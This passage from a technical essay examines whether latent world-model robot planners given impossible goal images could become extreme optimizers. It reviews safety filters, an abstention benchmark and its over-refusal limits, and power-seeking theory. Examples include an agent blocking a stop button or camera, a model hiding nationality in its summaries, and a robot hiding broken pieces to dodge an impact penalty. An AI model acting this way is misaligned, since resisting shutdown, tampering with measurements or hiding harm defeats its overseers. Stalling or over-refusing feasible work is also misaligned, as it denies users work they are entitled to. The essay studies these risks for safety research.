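| Block task (%) | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent safety filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| With predictor disagreement | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
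| With simple variance among predictors | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

The last row shows the effect of too much caution. Simple variance also includes ordinary randomness in the measure of danger. Using it prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

A test with a simulated car shows why the filter should check actions as well as predicted states. A filter based on a novelty score for the predicted state alone recognized 56 percent of unsafe states. Scoring the state and action together raised this to 87 percent, and using predictor disagreement raised it to 95 percent. Similarly, Tian and colleagues' adversarial plans usually had predicted end states that looked ordinary.

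Seo and colleagues also add an explicit rule for stopping:

- If V at the predicted next state is high enough, execute the proposed action.
- If it isn't, and the predictors agree about the safety action, execute the safety action.
- If they disagree about the safety action too, halt.

They recommend that the robot then ask a person for help. In a real block-tower game, the robot kept working when they changed the color of the target block, and halted when the scene looked very different from the training data. The robot has an actual stop command, but it halts because it can't predict what its safest action will do. If the shelf is missing and everything else looks familiar, the predictors may agree perfectly.

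Predictors trained on the same data can also agree and be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrate this with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast on a slippery patch as it did in training. Predictor disagreement hardly changed on the patch, and the car hit an obstacle. Their own filter measures the error directly, as the distance between the predicted embedding and the one the camera image produces a moment later:

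e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖

The filter keeps a list of these prediction errors and derives a radius q from them. It then searches for the lowest V within distance q of the predicted next state, instead of checking V only at that state. The radius grows when errors exceed it and shrinks when the model is accurate, up to a limit set from held-out recordings. On the slippery patch, the error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time.

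They also tested a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the world model had only its natural errors, the arm toppled the vase least often with their filter. When they made the model worse, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and triggering the safety action until the robot stalled. Cao and Bansal point out that an unfinished task is usually better than a failure because the robot can try again.

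They replayed recorded movements in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Under normal conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failing throws. When the world model received outdated images, their filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others.

The error signal could help with impossible goals, because it stays high when a robot pushes against a wall that its model expects to give way. But in this filter, a high error only lowers the estimate of safety. If pushing the wall is nowhere near a labeled failure, V may stay above the threshold and the robot keeps pushing. A designer could make the robot give up on a goal after repeated high errors, but none of these experiments tested that.

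### Robots that decline instructions

*The Yes-Man Syndrome*, an abstention benchmark for robots that follow natural-language instructions, pairs 1,250 images with 6,069 instructions that the robot should decline or question. The planners are vision-language models, which write a plan from an image and an instruction.

The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0 percent of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots, abstained on 16.5 percent, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2 percent. The models did best when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, abstaining 41.3 percent of the time. When several objects fitted the description, they abstained only 2.6 percent of the time and usually picked one of the objects. Giving GPT 5.4 more time to reason made it abstain less often.

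In a test on 1,000 instructions, a few added sentences telling Gemini Robotics ER when to abstain raised its abstention rate from 18.2 to 90.8 percent, and adding examples raised it to 93.6 percent. With both additions, GPT 5.4 Mini's rate rose from 15.4 to 88.6 percent. The models could evidently detect most of these problems but had usually tried to carry out the instructions anyway.

These rates probably overstate how well the prompts would work in a home. Abstaining is the correct response to every instruction in the benchmark, so a model that declined everything would score 100 percent. The scores don't measure how many ordinary requests the prompted models would refuse. Only 50 of the instructions are physically infeasible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, so the benchmark also provides little evidence about that category.

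A latent planner has no text input, so such a prompt can't help it. Goal images also raise different problems from instructions. An unedited photograph rules out many absurd requests, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, because it can only show a state that existed at some time. But this robot may still be unable to bring that state about now.

The planner could still refuse based on the predicted distance left at the end of its best plan, the gain over doing nothing, an estimate of feasibility from the current and goal images, or the prediction error after its first movements. A vision-language model could also compare the two images before planning starts and list objects that appear only in the goal. That would catch the missing mug and probably the missing shelf, but not a mug glued to the table.

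### The cost of refusing feasible goals

Whether a robot should attempt a doubtful goal depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the goal is feasible, B the value of completing the task and H the average damage from attempting it when it is infeasible. If refusing costs nothing beyond the lost task, and attempts at feasible goals succeed without damage, the robot should try when

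pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (B + H)

If the damage from attempting an impossible goal would be nine times the benefit of reaching a feasible one, the robot should try only when it is more than 90 percent sure the goal is feasible. If a safety filter reduces the damage until it equals the benefit, the robot needs to be only more than 50 percent sure. The robot can therefore reasonably refuse fewer feasible goals, even if the filter can't recognize impossible ones.

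The rejection rule in the earlier example caught 9 or 10 impossible goals and wrongly refused about 50 feasible ones. By this calculation, the rule is worth using only if the harm from attempting an impossible goal is more than about five times the value of a completed task. That may be true of a robot working among glasses, but probably not of one that sorts foam blocks or usually just parks its arm.

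Asking the user often does less harm than either mistake. If a question has a penalty of k and the user knows the answer, asking is better than trying whenever (1 − p)H > k. With H at 9 and k at 0.1, the robot should ask when the chance that the goal is impossible exceeds about 1 percent. But if it asks that often, users may start to approve its questions without reading them.

A latent planner could check a plan with the user by showing a picture of the predicted result, since decoders like the one used with DINO-WM can turn predicted embeddings into images. If the goal were a mug on a shelf and the picture showed the mug balanced on a laptop, the user would reject the plan. But if the plan is adversarial, the picture would show the mug on the shelf even though the plan wouldn't put it there, and the user would approve it.

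## Whether the argument about unbounded maximizers applies

A user who approves each plan, or a filter that vetoes some of them, can stop only the harm they detect. Several writers on AI risk think such checks will fail with a very capable goal-seeking system, because it could keep finding slight improvements that nobody thought to forbid. If they are right, an impossible goal might be the worst kind to give a latent planner, since some distance to the goal always remains.

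### The argument and its premises

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and keep their measures of success from being corrupted. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless designers counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is turned off, so by its own measure of success it should prevent that. It should also take resources from others if those resources would help it play.

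Bostrom (2012) generalized this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* as the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that, if the thesis is true, people can predict part of an agent's behavior without knowing its final goal.

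A modest goal does not avoid the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32, then check again. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action would add more. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the same argument with ten paperclips.

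Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a similar example in a 2016 talk. In the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a robot's utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so it keeps pouring water to raise the probability slightly. This floods the workshop, which its utility function doesn't penalize. It also builds other robots to finish the job in case someone suspends it.

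For a latent planner to behave like this when given an impossible goal, several things would have to be true together:

- The planner can still lower its cost.
- Its possible actions include drastic ones that would lower the cost.
- Its world model predicts that they would.
- The benefit arrives within the planning horizon, or replanning makes up for a short horizon.
- No other term in the cost outweighs the benefit.

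### A cost that stops falling

The cauldron robot's utility is bounded, but the robot keeps going because its probability of success never quite reaches 1. So the fact that a latent distance can't fall below zero doesn't answer the argument by itself. But a standard latent planner predicts one embedding for each plan, not a probability of success. If that embedding matches the goal exactly, a second check can't improve the score.

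A small exception arises when the predictor is trained on squared error, because it then tends to output the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a plan puts a cup on a tray 99 percent of the time, which matches the goal embedding exactly, and otherwise drops it, which leaves the embedding at a distance of 10 from the goal. The average embedding is then 0.1 from the goal, for a squared cost of 0.01. A more careful plan that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time has a cost of 0.0001. Bostrom's point therefore applies in principle, but the gain is only about one ten-thousandth of the cost of a dropped cup, and present predictors make much larger errors than that.

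When a goal is infeasible, some distance to it always remains, but a planner with an exact model stays put at the nearest reachable state because no action would bring it closer. The paperclip agent differs because another check always raises its expected utility a little.

However, the nearest reachable state depends on what the agent can do. If a robot could order a new shelf and mount it on the wall, the goal that requires the missing shelf would become feasible. An agent with more abilities faces fewer impossible goals, but it also has more ways to get closer to those that remain.

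### Actions and what the model predicts about them

Yudkowsky notes that a poor utility function might still work if the robot could only leave the cauldron full or empty, but it causes problems when the robot has more options. Current latent planners have few options. V-JEPA 2-AC can only make short movements with a robot hand, and the agent in Push-T can only move its pusher. Neither can buy anything, copy itself or use a computer network. A robot hand can still do harm, for example by breaking a glass or pulling out a cable.

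The world model also has to predict what a drastic action would achieve. A standard predictor predicts outcomes as if the robot will execute every action in a candidate plan. It has no input for a person who might press the stop button, so preventing the press can't improve a plan's predicted score.

A more complete model could change that. Suppose that, with probability 0.2, a person presses the stop button before the robot reaches a feasible goal, leaving the cost at 10. The robot could prevent this by blocking the button first, but the detour would leave its arm slightly short of the target, at a cost of 0.5.

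| Plan | Cost if nobody can interrupt | Expected cost with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Block the button first | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ordinary planner goes straight to the goal, and the better-informed one blocks the button. (The numbers are invented, and the second planner would have to rank plans by expected cost.)

An impossible goal weakens this incentive. If the nearest reachable state has a cost of 8 instead of 0, going straight there has an expected cost of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.4, while blocking the button first has an expected cost of 8.5. An interruption raises the planner's cost by less because the planner can't get much closer to the goal anyway. Once it has arrived, being switched off doesn't raise its cost at all if the arm and the objects stay where they are. How strongly a planner would resist interruption therefore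 depends more on how much it can still reduce the distance than on the residual distance, which is a poor measure of that resistance.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of instrumental convergence for Markov decision processes, which describe a world by its states, the available actions and the probabilities of what follows. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

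POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a randomly drawn reward function, E is the average over such draws, V* is the highest total reward the agent can obtain from state s, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a permanently shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can immediately move to either of two resting states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With ten resting states, its power would be about 0.91.

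Turner and colleagues then prove that, if the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, the action with more options tends to be optimal. To define "tends to", they take any reward function, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favor each action. The version of the result that holds for every discount needs symmetries that few environments have. A more widely applicable version covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, and it implies that these agents usually avoid being shut down.

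Suppose an agent's reward is 1 in one resting state, its goal, and 0 everywhere else. If there are 100 resting states, one of which is being shut down, then 99 of the 100 possible goals require the agent to avoid shutdown. But if the goal is unreachable, the reward is zero whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including one that allows shutdown. Latent distance also rewards getting closer to the goal, and any pressure toward drastic action on an impossible goal comes from that partial credit.

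An agent's tendency to prefer the direction with more options also depends on its horizon. With γ = 0, the agent optimizes only the next state's reward and has no such tendency if all rewards come from the same distribution. A latent planner with a horizon of H steps scores only the state at the end of those steps, so options it could use later have no value.

Keeping options open can also prevent damage. Turner and colleagues point out that optimal policies would tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it leaves fewer possible futures. A short-horizon planner lacks this reason to avoid breaking the vase.

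These theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds, and current latent planners are far from optimal. A later result may cover them. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that a broad class of "retargetable" decision-makers, whose objective can be switched among many goals, also tend toward states with more options. A latent planner fits that description well, since a user can change its goal by giving it a new photograph. Nobody seems to have checked whether latent planners meet the result's other conditions.

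*The Veto Variable* also notes Turner's argument that trained policies do not optimize reward. This is a good reason not to apply the theorems directly to a policy network. It is a weaker reason not to apply them to a latent planner, which computes its cost and searches for the minimum every time it plans.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of instrumental convergence to argue that AI systems will seek power. *Instrumental Convergence?* argues that most of the means on Bostrom's list are not convergent if an agent's desires are drawn at random. One reply is that the models behind this conclusion leave out actions that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. For latent planners, the kinds of photographs people take are in any case more informative than random desires.

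### An experiment on horizon length

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a longer horizon leads an agent to tamper with its supervision. In its Camera Dropbox task, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent can block the camera with one box, which lets it put both boxes in the hole.

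Blocking the camera gives no immediate reward and takes a few steps. It increases the agent's total reward only through the second box, which adds 1, so it is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps and the agent looks far enough ahead to count that reward. Agents with a long horizon blocked the camera, while fully short-sighted ones did not.

A short-sighted agent normally can't complete a long task. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, therefore adds an overseer's judgment of how useful each action will be later:

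chosen action = argmax over a of [immediate reward(a) + approval(a)]

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. When they added noise to the approval signal in Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but at some horizons it still performed well without tampering.

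The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In another task, a language model summarized loan applications and then decided on them, and was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality. When the approval came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries.

A latent planner's foresight can come from a person or from the planner itself. A user who gives V-JEPA 2-AC three goal images in sequence chooses the intermediate states, much as MONA's overseer approves steps. The upper planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* chooses its own intermediate targets, so no person has judged whether they are acceptable.

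Farquhar and colleagues stress that short horizons don't prevent harm that takes a single step. They also warn that a network trained for short-term reward can still behave as if it planned further ahead. This second problem is smaller in a latent planner, because the horizon limits the search itself.

### What replanning adds

Each plan covers a limited time, but the planner makes many plans in succession. If its model is exact and it carries out each plan in full, it can reach any outcome through a series of stages, as long as each stage lowers the distance and fits within the horizon.

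Suppose the mug in the photograph is 40 cm higher than the table and the robot has a pile of books, each 4 cm thick. In one plan, it can lift the mug, slide a book underneath and set the mug down. If raising the mug reduces the latent distance by more than the visible book increases it, the planner does this repeatedly. After ten plans, the mug stands on a 40 cm stack of books, although no single plan included building the whole stack.

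The planner wouldn't fetch the books from another room if the trip took longer than its horizon, because the trip brings no improvement until a book is under the mug. Gathering resources in advance usually has a similarly delayed benefit. *Superintelligence 12* argues that, for agents in general, short time horizons reduce the value of long-term investments relative to direct work on the task.

Replanning can also look like resistance. If a person takes the mug off the tower, the distance to the goal rises, and the next plan may put the mug back. The planner does this without any model of the person, and it would do the same if the mug had fallen. But to prevent the person from reaching the mug, the planner would have to predict the interference.

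The benchmarks stop the planner after a fixed number of steps. A household robot might have no such limit, or its software might restart the task automatically after a failure.

### Showing the camera a picture of the goal

An agent can also tamper with the measurement of its success instead of changing the world. Writers on AI call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats ignored food and pressed a lever that stimulated their brains. Omohundro describes a chess robot that keeps its number of wins in a register. If its utility is the number in the register, the robot can increase it without playing. His remedy is to define utility by what should happen in the world.

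A latent planner has no direct access to what happens in the world. Its cost is

‖E(I(s)) − g‖

where I(s) is the image that the camera records in state s. Any state in which the camera sees the goal photograph has a cost of about zero, whether or not the mug is on the shelf. The robot's arm can't change the stored vector g, but it may be able to change what the camera sees.

The argument fits an impossible goal unusually well. Any attempt to achieve the goal in the room leaves some latent distance, while a good enough picture of the goal in front of the camera removes nearly all of it.

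To tamper with the view of a fixed camera, the robot would have to find a print of the goal photograph and hold it in front of the lens. The training recordings probably contain nothing similar, so the model would have no basis for predicting the result. Tampering is much easier with a camera on the robot's wrist. Suppose the user has left a tablet on the counter displaying the goal photograph. The best plan that attempts the real task leaves a distance of 6, while turning the wrist camera toward the tablet leaves 2. Turning the camera is an ordinary movement, and the model has learned how the view changes when the wrist moves. The planner might choose the tablet even when the goal is feasible, if the real task takes longer than its planning horizon.

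A robot does no harm just by pointing its camera at a tablet. The danger is that the remaining latent distance to the goal is small, so a check based on that distance would wrongly count the task as done. The robot might also knock something over on the way to the tablet.

Camera Dropbox shows that an agent will tamper with a camera when its reward, actions and horizon all favor it, but that agent acted in a tiny grid where it could compute the exact consequences of its actions. There seems to be no published test of whether a latent planner would show its camera a picture of its goal. Some existing designs would make this harder. DUET-DINO also compares the view from a fixed camera, a 3D sensor would detect that the tablet displaying the picture is flat, and a cost that includes the arm's measured position would rise if the arm left its target pose.

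### The case for expecting extreme behavior

People who expect extreme optimization from any capable goal-seeker can agree that current latent planners won't take over computers or guard their off switches, but argue that these planners are safe mainly because they are weak. Their models are inaccurate, their planning horizons are short and they have few actions available. Researchers are working to remove all of these limits because they also prevent useful work. Omohundro's drives are supposed to appear in sufficiently advanced systems, so their absence from a planner that struggles to pick up a box is only weak evidence that more capable planners would lack them.

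A latent planner also minimizes without a stopping threshold, the feature the argument depends on most. Omohundro adds that a capable system treats a barrier to its goal as another problem to solve. In a latent planner, that would mean finding plans that a safety rule doesn't cover.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* describes an AI that is given a partly impossible request and carries out only the possible part, with an unbalanced and harmful result. An impossible goal photograph could cause a similar failure. A small example would be a planner that builds a tower because the shelf is gone, which requires neither self-preservation nor a long-term plan.

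### The case for local scope and guardrails

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system can plan well without any tendency to seek power. Most existing AI systems are tools with a local scope. They do a limited amount of computation on an input and then stop. They can't represent themselves as part of the world, and they have no preference for continuing to run. The paper counts planners with long horizons among these systems, so it treats what a system represents as more important than how many steps it looks ahead.

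Current latent planners fit this description. Each one scores a single goal image over a limited time and has no model of its own off switch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also identify what would undermine the protection. Let c be the current instruction, and suppose a general-purpose assistant maximizes its reward over all the instructions it receives:

U = Σ_t R(s_t, c_t)

This assistant gains by getting people to give it easier instructions. A household robot scored this way could lower its total cost by persuading the user to show it photographs of scenes that already exist. Latent planners don't add up their costs across goals, so they gain nothing from this. For systems with a wider scope, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest preferences that never compare outcomes under different instructions, though they say it is unclear how to build this at scale.

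LeCun offers a different defense. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that plans by minimizing predicted costs, some of which are hard-wired so that learning can't change them. LeCun has since proposed using such fixed costs as guardrails. The agent would then minimize

C(a) + K · v(a)

where v(a) is the predicted probability that plan a violates a safety rule and K is the penalty. The planner can't skip the rule, because the rule is part of what it minimizes.

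Penalizing violations by K works better for a planner that minimizes latent distance than for an unbounded maximizer, because distance can't fall below zero. If doing nothing leaves a distance of C₀, no plan can improve on it by more than C₀. Any K above C₀ therefore makes a plan that is certain to commit a violation worse than doing nothing, even when the goal is impossible. An agent with an unlimited reward might always find a gain larger than K.

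The guarantee is weaker for uncertain violations. If a plan gains 5 and has a 1 percent chance of breaking something, K has to exceed 500 to block it. But a very large K would also block useful plans whenever v was slightly above zero by mistake. Like a learned safety filter, v depends on the model's predictions and misses harm that the images don't show.

### Penalizing changes to the room

A designer could try to avoid listing every kind of harm by penalizing change in general. Yudkowsky discusses an impact penalty that compares the world after action a with the world after the null action. In embedding space, a planner could minimize

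‖ẑ(a) − g‖ + β‖ẑ(a) − ẑ(∅)‖

where ẑ(∅) is the predicted embedding if the robot does nothing and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a β of 1 or more, the triangle inequality implies that no plan can score better than doing nothing, so β has to be smaller.

Suppose the goal is at a distance of 10 from the null outcome. A plan that reaches it exactly also changes the embedding by 10. With a β of 0.9, that plan scores 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is better than the 10 for doing nothing. Now suppose the goal is infeasible, and the best plan changes the embedding by 5 but leaves a distance of 6. It scores 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5, so the planner does nothing. The penalty allows a plan that reaches the goal but blocks one that changes the embedding too much for the distance it closes.

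The penalty would be an attractive way to handle impossible goals, but it would make short-horizon planners stall more often, because the first part of a long feasible task often changes the scene without bringing it much closer to the goal. A goal image from another camera could also cause the robot to refuse a feasible task.

Yudkowsky lists other ways impact penalties fail. The agent may cancel out the good effects of its work, or make the world look as though it had done nothing. The second failure is particularly likely here because the penalty measures only changes visible to the camera. A robot that broke a vase and hid the pieces behind a box might receive a smaller penalty than one that left them on the table.

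### Which premises are changing

The premises don't all change together as planners improve.

| What the argument needs | Latent planners so far | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A cost that can still fall | Only until the nearest reachable state | More kinds of action, which bring new states within reach |
| Drastic actions | Mostly small movements of an arm or pusher | Mobile robots, tools, access to software or money |
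| A model of their effects | Objects and the robot's body, but not interruption | Training data with interruptions and moved cameras |
| A benefit within the horizon | Seconds of movement | Longer rollouts and upper planners |
| Long-term pursuit | Only by stages that each lower the distance | Automatic restarts, or a cost added up over many tasks |

The planning horizon is growing fastest, partly because of hierarchical planning. But *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* shows that a longer horizon need not bring new kinds of action. For its robot arm, the higher-level predictor was trained on recorded segments of at most four seconds, and the search limits macro-actions to the range of values found in training. Such a planner can combine familiar movements into a longer task, including a harmful one, but it is unlikely to find a use for an off switch that doesn't appear in the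 recordings.

Better models remove plans that succeed only in the model's prediction and make penalties for damage more reliable, but they also make it easier to find harmful plans that really would bring the robot closer to the goal. A model that learns from its own deployment might eventually predict that the arm stops moving after a person presses a button.

An experiment in simulation could separate these effects. A robot arm would receive a goal photograph of a mug on a shelf, and the shelf would be missing in half the episodes. The scene around the arm would include fragile objects that could support the mug, a stop button that a simulated person sometimes presses, and a card showing the goal photograph. The researchers would run each scene with several planning horizons, and with both a learned predictor and an exact copy of the simulator. They would use the simulator's records instead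 of the latent distance to count broken objects, attempts to block the button and attempts to fill the camera's view with the card.

If the maximizer argument applies, damage and tampering should increase with the horizon much more when the shelf is missing than when it is present. Planning with the exact simulator would show whether better predictions increase both. To test the argument about local scope, the researchers could train one predictor on recordings in which the button stops the arm and another on recordings without a button. If only planners with the first predictor block the button, and only at longer horizons, then blocking depends on what the predictor represents as well as on the horizon.
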